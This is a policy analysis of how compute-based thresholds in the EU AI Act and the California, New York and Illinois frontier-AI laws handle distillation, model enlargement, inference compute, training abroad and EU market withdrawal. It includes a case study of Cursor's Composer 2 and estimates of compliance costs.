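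Other parts of the guidelines could bring the developer within the rules. The Commission interprets "model" broadly and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It might treat a provider's own student as a later stage of the teacher, especially if the student started from some of the teacher's parameters. The guidelines also count a model as on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A regulator could argue that a teacher whose outputs trained a commercial student fits that description. Both arguments are plausible, but the guidelines contain no example that supports either.

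In California, training the teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations makes the company a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the teacher. The teacher's training probably does not count towards the student's total, because distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and so is hard to call a modification. In that case, the company would not have to produce a transparency report when it released the student. If it is a large frontier developer, its internal-risk summaries to the state would still have to cover the teacher.

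The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, addressed this gap with a tier for distilled models, which Governor Hochul's amendments later removed. According to Gluck, the tier covered only models distilled from another frontier model. At Heim's price for chip time, its cost test of 5 million dollars is about 4 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of the general threshold. The act applied only to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars training frontier models, so the tier would have covered a large company's own smaller models but not a model that a start-up spent 6 million dollars distilling from a rival's.

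Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student took, or dividing the threshold for distilled models by the expected saving in compute, which would lower it to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They argue that enforcement would be manageable, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 by the end of 2024. But they acknowledge that distillation is cheap, and that a team of six people developed one well-known distilled model, Orca. If most developers come to train partly on other models' outputs, the lower threshold would apply to nearly everyone.

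### Reusing and enlarging earlier models

Two related techniques come from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns a task from a trained model's demonstrations and may go on to surpass that model. Reincarnation uses an earlier model's learning to shorten the training of its successor. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of roughly tenfold when either technique is used to match the earlier model's performance, but only two- to fivefold when reincarnation is used to surpass it.

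Under the EU guidelines, the earlier model's training compute counts toward the new model's total if the new model starts from the earlier one's parameters. If the new model only learns from the earlier one's outputs, the rules for distillation and synthetic data seem to apply instead. SB 53 probably makes a similar distinction, since the phrase "a preceding foundation model" fits a model whose parameters are reused much better than one that only supplies examples.

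Developers can also enlarge an existing model by copying its parameters into part of a bigger network, adding new ones and continuing the training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. The EU total includes the compute used to train the copied parameters, and SB 53 covers enlargement if it is a "material modification". If a different company enlarges the model, the one-third rule and the two readings of SB 53 apply as before.

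Even when both stages are counted, enlarging a smaller model can keep the total under the threshold because it takes less compute than training from scratch. If a model would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch and enlargement halves that, the total is 7.5 × 10^24, and the EU presumption does not apply to a model with the same abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos found published savings of between 20 and 76 percent. The study with the highest figure, which was for a small image model, also reported savings of 39 and 60 percent for language models. Pistillo and Villalobos propose thresholds for enlarged models of 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest saving.

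### Compute spent when the model is used

Inference, the computing a finished model does to answer requests, does not change the model's parameters, so it is not training and does not count towards either total. A regulator also could not know the amount in advance, because it depends on what users later ask the model to do.

Whether a calculation counts towards the EU total depends on what happens to its output. The compute a model uses to write 100 solutions to a maths problem counts if this happens during reinforcement learning, but not if a customer asks the finished model for 100 solutions and picks the best.

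According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can improve a model's performance as much as training it with about 100 times more compute. Gains usually level off after that, but they continue in maths and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform some tasks as well as one trained with 10^26. The developer or its customers would pay for the extra compute on every request, so this is an expensive way to keep a widely used product below a threshold.

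Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If its developer spends 10^15 instead, they add two orders of magnitude to the training total, for 10^26. (They describe this increase as three orders of magnitude, although it is four.)

The difficulty is that a model has no single level of compute per request. Users often choose how long it should work, and the developer of an open-weight model does not control this, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The EU's capability test partly solves this, because the Commission can evaluate how a model performs when given plenty of compute, but SB 53 has no such test.

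### A real case: Cursor's Composer

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, continued pre-training it on data that was mostly code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, put the base model's share of Composer 2's compute at roughly a quarter.

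Moonshot's compute can be estimated with the architecture method. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, puts the Kimi K2 training data at 15.5 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If that is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor added about 9 × 10^24. The two companies' shares pass the EU threshold only when added together.

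Cursor added about three times the original compute, which is nine times the one-third limit. When the Commission published the limit in July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach that level and called the limit "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2 appears to have passed it eight months later. Cursor would also exceed the fallback limit, which is only 3.3 × 10^22 for a base model below 10^25. Cursor would therefore be the provider of a new model, and because Composer 2 starts from Moonshot's parameters, Moonshot's compute would count towards Composer 2's total.

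This estimate is close enough to the threshold that small errors matter. Composer 2 passes 10^25 only if the base model took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The figure for Kimi K2.5 could be higher than 3 × 10^24 if Moonshot trained it further after K2. Robinson's ratio is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pre-training rather than of all compute, in which case reinforcement learning would raise the total. But Cursor may have counted work that the Commission would exclude, such as its trial of the same method on a smaller Qwen model.

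The next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base, and Cursor attributed 85 percent of the compute budget to its own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the base accounted for the other 15 percent, the total is about 2 × 10^25 operations, and Cursor's share alone is above the EU threshold.

Cursor could argue that Composer is not a general-purpose model, but this argument looks weak unless Cursor can show that the additional training removed most of the base model's other abilities. The guidelines exempt models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as built specifically for agentic coding, which is programming work done over many steps. But the Commission's examples of narrow models include ones that transcribe speech or play chess.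 Composer started as a general model, and Cursor's report lists answering questions and writing plans among its uses. The guidelines also treat code as a kind of text.

Cursor could also accept that Composer is general-purpose and contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. This would be harder because Cursor itself calls Composer 2 a "frontier-level coding model", so it would have to argue that matching the leaders in one field is not enough.

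Three companies helped make Composer 2. Moonshot trained the base model, Cursor did the later training, and, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Fireworks hosted the model for reinforcement learning. If Cursor offers Composer in the EU, the duties for the modified model would fall on Cursor, because it developed that version and sells it under its own name. Hosting the model would not ordinarily make Fireworks a provider.

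None of this has any effect in California, because both versions are far below 10^26 operations even if Cursor has to count all of Moonshot's compute. The next model could exceed that threshold. Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), using ten times as much total compute, or about 2 × 10^26 operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. There would be no earlier model's compute to dispute, but California might have to decide which of the two partners "has used" the compute.

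## Does training in another country, or not releasing in Europe, avoid the duties?

Training in another country avoids almost none of the duties. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it, and California's SB 53 has no wording about place. New York's RAISE Act mentions where a company develops its model, but offering the model to New Yorkers is enough to bring it under the law. Not releasing a model in the EU usually avoids the AI Act's duties for models. Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe several times, but in the clearest cases they blamed data protection or competition law, and training compute does not seem to have been the reason.

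### What ties the AI Act to Europe

Under Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or where the model was trained. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) adds that the duties apply whether or not customers pay.

Under Recital 106 of the Act, a provider that places a model on the EU market should follow the Act's copyright duty regardless of where the copying for training took place. Copyright is the one duty where the place of training might seem to matter, because training involves copying text and images, and a developer might choose to train in a country that allows this more freely. Although Recital 106 is only a recital, it shows that the lawmakers had considered training abroad.

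The company's own location does matter, because a provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the EU market. Mondaq's *A practical guide to the extraterritorial reach of the AI Act* calls this role crucial because it gives the authorities a contact in the EU.

A developer can also reach the EU market indirectly. Suppose an American company licenses its model only to a Canadian software firm, which sells a product built on it in France. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines generally treat the American company as the model's provider, but if that company has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Canadian firm becomes the provider instead. Excluding Europe in a contract therefore passes the duties to whoever brings the model into the EU, and that firm may know little about how the developer trained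 it.

Selling only a model's output in the EU is a less certain way to avoid the duties. White & Case notes that the Act covers the provider of an AI system if people in the EU use the system's output. That rule applies to AI systems (finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool) and does not by itself trigger the duties for models. But an American consultancy that used its own unreleased model to write every report it sold in Germany could have duties as a model provider, because under the Commission's guidelines, internal use that is essential to a product counts as placing the model on the market.

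### What ties the state laws to a state

The enacted text of SB 53, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not limit "frontier developer" to companies with an office, a data centre or a customer in California. Read literally, the law covers a company in Abu Dhabi that has never done business in the state.

A court would be unlikely to apply California's statute to conduct outside the state, because California's courts presume that a state statute does not govern such conduct unless the legislature indicated otherwise. The presumption would probably not help a developer with Californian customers, since releasing a model to them is conduct inside the state.

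The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the companion to the Assembly bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Any one of the three links is enough. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a developer that trains in Texas but sells subscriptions in New York is covered.

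The word "operating" describes the model and does not specify who has to be operating it, which could have odd results. If a bank in Manhattan downloads a model from a developer with no other connection to New York and runs it on its own machines, the model is operating in the state, and the developer arguably has duties there because of what the bank did. The separate requirement to file a disclosure statement is clearer, because it applies to a large developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York.

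Illinois falls between the two. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate's version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has a filing requirement like New York's that covers only models a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in this State". The bill's main duties have no such limit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments to that version.

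The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the California, New York and Illinois laws all reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which it takes to mean every major frontier developer in the world. This is a sensible practical summary, but California's law is broader because it does not make accessibility a condition, and New York's is slightly broader because it also covers developing a model in the state, even if nobody else can use it.

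### Constitutional limits on the states

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against trade from elsewhere or burden it excessively, a doctrine called the Dormant Commerce Clause. The Future of Privacy Forum and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* both suggest that the RAISE Act's territorial clause, which SB 53 lacks, could help it survive a challenge on this ground.

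The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all of those pigs lived in other states, but the Court held that large effects on farms elsewhere were not enough to strike down the law. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that sold its model in California and challenged SB 53. The developer also could not easily claim discrimination, because the law treats Californian companies and companies from elsewhere alike.

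The comparison with California's pork law is weaker for a model that a company trains and uses entirely outside the state. The pork law regulated sales within California, but SB 53, read literally, also covers such a model. New York's clause excludes that case. The difference matters for very few companies, since a developer able to pay for 10^26 operations will nearly always have customers or staff in California.

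A state also needs jurisdiction over the company it sues. The Constitution requires a meaningful connection between the defendant and the state, which is easy to show for a firm with paying customers there and much harder for a foreign firm that only posted files on the internet.

### Federal rules depended more on place and nationality

Location and nationality mattered more in the federal measures that used the 10^26 figure. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report the existence and location of very large computing clusters. It also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers, but not American ones, who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

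The department's proposed reporting rule of 2024 applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to people in the United States. An American developer could not have avoided it by training abroad in its own name. A foreign company training in its own country would have been exempt, even if it sold the model to Americans. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the duties depend on where the model is sold, whatever the developer's nationality.

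The AI Diffusion Rule, which the department later rescinded, went furthest. It controlled exports of model parameters and divided countries into groups, giving 18 close allies relatively free access to advanced chips and limiting access for most others, including the Gulf states. An American firm planning a training run in the Gulf would have needed American authorisation for its chips.

The US government has since restricted access to models by nationality, without any compute threshold. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive blocking non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such a directive can keep a model out of Europe even if its developer is willing to meet every EU duty.

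### Three cases

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in the United Arab Emirates and offers it worldwide. The company has the EU's systemic-risk duties because the model is on the EU market and its training compute is 20 times the threshold. It is also a frontier developer under California and Illinois law, and under New York law because it deploys the model there. These duties would be the same if it had trained the model in Texas. If it had used only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have the EU duties but none under the three state laws, wherever it trained the model.

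Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights worldwide on a public website. The AI Act's definition of a provider covers models supplied "for payment or free of charge" (SpringLex, 2024), and the Commission's guidelines give uploading to a public repository as an example of placing on the market. Freshfields notes that some open-source models are exempt from important duties, but models with systemic risk are not. The company therefore has the full set of EU duties.

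The duties are hard to enforce against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the EU. The Commission can impose a fine, but the company may not pay it. An order to withdraw the model would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. With many physical products, the Commission could also turn to the firms that passed the product on. It cannot do so here because, as Freshfields points out, the Act's duties for importers and distributors apply to AI systems and not to general-purpose models. The Commission has real leverage only if the company wants something from Europe, such as paying customers for a hosted version.

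In the United States, the model's origin does not matter because the model is below the states' threshold. At 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier model under the text of California's SB 53, and New York could base its claim on anyone running the model in the state. Both states would still have the same difficulty establishing jurisdiction and collecting penalties.

Location can make a difference when a company uses a model only internally. Suppose an American company with no New York presence trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Texas and lets only its own staff use it. The RAISE Act does not apply until someone develops or operates the model in New York. It could therefore apply if the company opened a New York office whose engineers use the model, or ran part of the training in a New York data centre.

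California's law, as written, covers a company wherever it trains its models. A court would have little reason to doubt that the law applies to a company headquartered in San Francisco. A company with no connection to the state could raise both the presumption that state law doesn't govern conduct outside the state and the constitutional argument.

The EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to SpringLex. Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model from the model duties if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps the company's engineers write experimental code meets those conditions, but one that screens job applicants in Paris probably does not, even though no customer uses it.

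| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link in the text | Placing on the EU market | None | Developed, deployed or operating in the state | None for main duties; filing requires a link to the state |
| US firm, 2 × 10^26 in the Gulf, sold worldwide | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chinese open weights, 5 × 10^25 | Covered, but hard to enforce | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
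| Internal use only, 2 × 10^26 in Texas | Usually not covered | Covered by the text; doubtful if the firm has no link to California | Not covered without a New York link | Covered by the text; doubtful without a link to Illinois |
| Does moving the data centre matter? | No | Not under the text | Only if it was the model's sole link to New York | For filing, only if it was the sole link to Illinois |

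### Products that companies have withheld from Europe

Withholding a product from Europe is a more effective way to avoid the AI Act than training it abroad, and several companies have done it. In a ProMarket summary of their research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that Meta and Apple cited legal uncertainty when they delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe. The two companies objected to different laws.

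In July 2024 Meta said it would release multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, but not in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection. A month earlier, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta had asked it to delay training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta released the multimodal Llama 3.2 models that September, the licence withheld the rights to them from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025.

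Training compute cannot explain which models Meta held back. In the same month as its announcement, Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B with no EU exclusion, although Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold. The largest multimodal Llama 3.2 model, which Meta withheld from Europeans, was probably below the threshold. It extended a 70-billion-parameter text model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives about 6 × 10^24 operations for that text model, and the added image training is unlikely to have taken the total past 10^25.

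The licence may not have given Meta much protection under the AI Act either. It let people in the EU use products that contained the multimodal models, so an American firm could build on Llama 3.2 and sell the result in Spain. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the provider's duties pass to that firm only if the developer has clearly excluded such use, and Meta had expressly allowed it.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their products to rivals, and argued that opening its products could compromise users' privacy and security. Apple did not cite the AI Act's threshold. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025.

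Google's delay was shorter and came before the AI Act was law. In June 2023 it postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data protection regulator complained that it had received too little information. Google launched Bard there the following month.

Tencent, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 under a licence that does not apply in the EU. Tencent does not explain the exclusion in the licence. The AI Act may have been a reason, but the compute threshold probably was not. Tencent reported that the model uses 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on seven trillion tokens, which implies about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold.

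These cases all predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for models began to apply, so they are weak evidence of how developers behave now that the Commission can impose fines. Companies also have reasons to blame regulation. Meta and Apple were both campaigning against the rules they cited, and a delay helps them make their case to politicians, whether or not the product was otherwise ready. None of the four cases involves a developer that sold its smaller models in Europe, withheld those above 10^25 operations and had no data protection or competition dispute to explain the difference. Such a case would be convincing evidence of avoiding the threshold.

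The cost of leaving the EU market also makes such a case less likely. A company that earns 15 percent of its turnover in the EU would give up yearly sales worth five times the AI Act's usual maximum fine, which is 3 percent of turnover. This comparison overstates the loss, because turnover is not profit and a provider that stays may also face compliance costs and repeated fines. But most large developers would need a stronger reason to leave than the fine alone. A company that earns almost nothing in Europe, such as one that gives its models away, would lose little revenue by leaving.

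### The Brussels effect and strategic fragmentation

One of two competing theories is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies following an EU rule worldwide because making a separate version for Europe would cost more. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. On this theory, a developer that had to evaluate its model for Europe would evaluate it for everyone, and the EU's lower threshold would in effect apply in California too.

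Lancieri and colleagues think this outcome is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They describe regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either extends its enforcement, for example to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies can then leave the market. Countries play the same game with each other as they compete for investment and try to promote their own industries. In the underlying article, *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments have to balance the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, because rules that differ too much between countries force companies to build separate products.

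They forecast "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control where it matters most to them and cooperate selectively elsewhere. They suggest that President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 may encourage companies to move operations to the United States, which they call an example of regulatory arbitrage. Under the AI Act, however, a company that moves its engineers and chips from Paris to Texas still has the same duties for every model it sells in Paris, and it also has to appoint a representative. Relocation can bring cheaper power, easier permits or looser data rules, but the company avoids the Act's model duties only if it also gives up the European market.

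The economics of AI models support both theories, one during training and the other at release. Training a separate large model for Europe would be very expensive, so any safety improvement a developer makes during training reaches all its customers. Blocking access from European addresses or adding a sentence to a licence costs almost nothing. Meta could easily release one set of parameters under a licence that excluded Europeans, whereas Apple could not cheaply make two kinds of phone.

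The products withheld from Europe support Lancieri and colleagues' account, though mostly for data protection and competition law. Even under those laws, companies more often delayed products than withheld them permanently. Bard arrived within weeks and Apple Intelligence in less than a year. Lancieri and colleagues' clearest example of withdrawal is Google and Meta leaving China, which had to do with censorship.

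For the safety rules that apply above the compute thresholds, the evidence points in the other direction. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and CSIS finds that the EU and US state rules share four core measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. This does not show that the EU caused the similarity, because the companies had started much of this before any law required it. SB 53's findings describe frontier AI frameworks as an existing industry practice, and CSIS attributes the convergence to governments and companies influencing one another. If legislators wrote down what the leading developers already did, their rules would be similar even without a Brussels effect.

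An Illinois bill came closer to importing EU rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate proposal from SB 315, would have treated developers that agreed to follow the EU's safety and security requirements as complying with the state's own. This would have spared companies from doing the same work twice, but it would not have brought models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations under state law unless the state also lowered its threshold.

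The stronger example of one jurisdiction's rules spreading is within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. Where the three laws differ, a company can follow the strictest. Illinois and New York both give developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents, so a company with a single nationwide procedure gains little from California's 15-day limit. That standard starts at 10^26 operations and gives developers no reason to extend their EU procedures to American releases of smaller models.

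## Is there evidence that developers have changed their training because of the lines?

None of the best-documented cases confirms that a developer shrank, split or moved a training run to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Meeting the duties above each threshold seems to be far less of a burden than limiting compute growth to avoid them. Avoidance could still be happening unnoticed, because outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal it. There is much better evidence that companies lobbied to narrow the laws.

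### The cost of the duties and the cost of a run

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that the chip time for a training run would cost about 10.4 million dollars at 10^25 operations and 104 million at 10^26. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation and 2 dollars an hour, then added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs. He also assumed training in an 8-bit number format. An H100 runs about half as fast in the more usual 16-bit format, so using it would roughly double both figures.

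The price per operation seems to have changed little by 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around 500 million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 5 × 10^26 operations, so each 10^26 operations cost about 100 million dollars. Both numbers are outside estimates, so the match with Clark's figure is only a rough check.

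The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from the last weeks of negotiations over the Act, estimated that compliance would cost about 980,000 euros for a model trained with 10^25 operations and 1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The policy organisation assumed that each model would need five extra staff for several months of internal testing, an outside evaluation that the model fails once and has to repeat, technical documentation and a quality management system.

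| | At 10^25 | At 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for one run (Clark) | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Total investment, including buying the chips (The Future Society) | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance cost (The Future Society) | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Compliance as a share of total investment | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| Compliance as a share of chip time, at $1.08 to the euro | About 10% | About 1.5% |

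The Future Society's percentages are small partly because it included the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. The last row of the table compares the same compliance cost with the chip time for a single run. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that they would be cheap. It priced a European Parliament draft that the final Act replaced. The Code of Practice gives no cost. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

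The US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents and expected to cover at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or 67,000 dollars at an assumed rate of 200 dollars an hour. The proposed rule required reports but no new testing.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimates that complying with the RAISE bill would take a company 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, got these numbers by having several language models read it, which is a weak method, and New York has since loosened the law. Even so, at the same hourly rate, his highest figure would cost about $560,000, half a percent of Clark's price for a run of 10^26 operations.

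If The Future Society's figures were ten times too low, compliance would cost about as much as the chip time for a training run at the EU threshold, but only about 15 percent as much as the chip time for a run at the US threshold. Any incentive to avoid a threshold is therefore strongest in Europe, among companies with small budgets.

The estimates leave out fines, the risk of revealing trade secrets, and delay. Delay could matter most to the leading companies. The Future Society assumed four months of extra internal testing at 10^25 operations and more than five at 10^26. Developers can do much of this testing during training, but a company racing its rivals would probably pay far more than a million euros to avoid releasing its model a month late.

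### What staying below a threshold would cost

Suppose a company's training compute grows fivefold a year, like that of the largest developers, and its next model is due to use 10^26 operations. If the company holds that model to 10^25, it gives up a factor of ten. The number of years of growth it loses, t, follows from

5^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43.

The company is now about 17 months behind its own schedule, assuming its training compute would have grown fivefold a year, or about 20 months behind at fourfold growth. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year. Each further year the company stays at 10^25 operations adds another year to the delay.

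A company whose planned run is just above a threshold gives up much less. Cutting the run from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to just under 10^25 sets the company back about six weeks of growth at the fivefold rate. If developers do avoid the thresholds, companies in this position are likely to be the first to do so.

### The pile-up test

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews a test that tax economists use for this kind of behaviour. If a tax starts at a certain level of sales, and firms hold back their sales to avoid it, unusually many firms will report sales just below that level. To measure the effect, economists fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at each level of sales, leaving out the region around the threshold. They then extend the curve across that region and compare it with the actual numbers.

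How firms cluster around a threshold depends on the rule. At a "kink", a firm pays a higher tax rate only on what it earns above the threshold, so firms gather around the threshold. At a "notch", crossing the threshold raises the firm's total tax at once, which should produce unusually many firms just below it and unusually few just above. The compute thresholds are notches, because exceeding one by a single operation triggers all the duties.

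For AI models, one could compare the number trained with 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations with the number trained with 10^25 to 2 × 10^25. On the pattern behind Kumar and Manning's forecast, each tenfold size range should hold roughly the same number of models, because total compute and the size of each model both rise about tenfold from one range to the next. These two narrower bands should also hold roughly equal numbers. With 20 models in total, one would expect about ten in each. If five developers had cut their runs to get under the threshold, there would be about 15 below it and five above.

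Current estimates of training compute could not distinguish 15 models just below the threshold and five just above it from ten on each side. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If errors of that size are equally likely in either direction, nearly half of the models that developers had stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations would appear to be above 10^25.

The benchmark method also has a bias that hides avoidance. It estimates high compute for models with high scores, so it would overestimate the compute of a developer that trained less and made up for it with better data. Epoch AI's researchers compiled their list by looking for models above 10^25 and did not try to count every model just below. If the totals counted under the law clustered just below the threshold, most outside estimates would cluster somewhere lower, because they leave out post-training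 and synthetic data.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be well above or well below the US threshold of 10^26 operations. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the hardware method gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. At 20 percent, the low end falls to 6 × 10^25, close to the 6.4 × 10^25 on Epoch AI's model list.

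The European Commission has better data, but only on models above its own threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a provider notifies the Commission if its estimate before a large run passes 10^25, so one that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations does not have to report it. The Commission could notice a shortage of models just above the threshold, but to find a pile-up below it, it would have to ask those providers for their figures. Outsiders have even less data, because the Commission had not yet published its required list of systemic-risk models, according to an undated guide by the law firm Metaverse Law.

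### What developers have done so far

Many developers crossed the EU threshold after the EU chose it. In December 2023 The Future Society counted two private-sector models above 10^25 operations, one from OpenAI and, provisionally, one from Inflection. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33. This growth is evidence against widespread avoidance, but only for the period before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

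Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Mistral's Mistral Large were each trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so each developer could have stayed under the EU threshold by using about a tenth less compute. Neither did, if the estimates are right, but Huawei may not have planned to sell its model in Europe, and Mistral released its model before the duties applied. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is just below the threshold, at 7.9 × 10^24, but a single model there is not evidence that a developer deliberately stopped short, since some models will fall just below any threshold by chance.

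Cursor's Composer 2 is the clearest case of two companies whose shares of the training compute pass the EU threshold only when added together. Saving money explains the arrangement much more simply than avoiding the rules does, because Cursor could download Moonshot's parameters instead of paying for pre-training. Cursor also published its share of the compute. A company hoping to avoid the rules would have had little reason to do that, since the share was far above the one-third limit at which Cursor became responsible for the model.

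Developers' own statements also do not establish that they meant to avoid the thresholds. Meta and Apple cited data protection and competition law as their reasons for holding products back from Europe. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations. This is consistent with avoiding the US threshold, but he disclosed it while arguing for a lower one.

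A company can also ignore its duties without changing its training. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026. More than 30 went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. The duty to publish a summary applies to every general-purpose model, whatever its compute, so these companies could not have avoided it by staying under 10^25.

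### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

The strongest reason to suspect that the US threshold has changed how developers train models is that so few models have passed it. Epoch AI knew of three by May 2026, far fewer than forecast. It also thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before.

Epoch AI attributes the change to better post-training. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would match one with $200 million of pre-training and much weaker post-training.

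The new techniques let OpenAI use less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have needed more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster". A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

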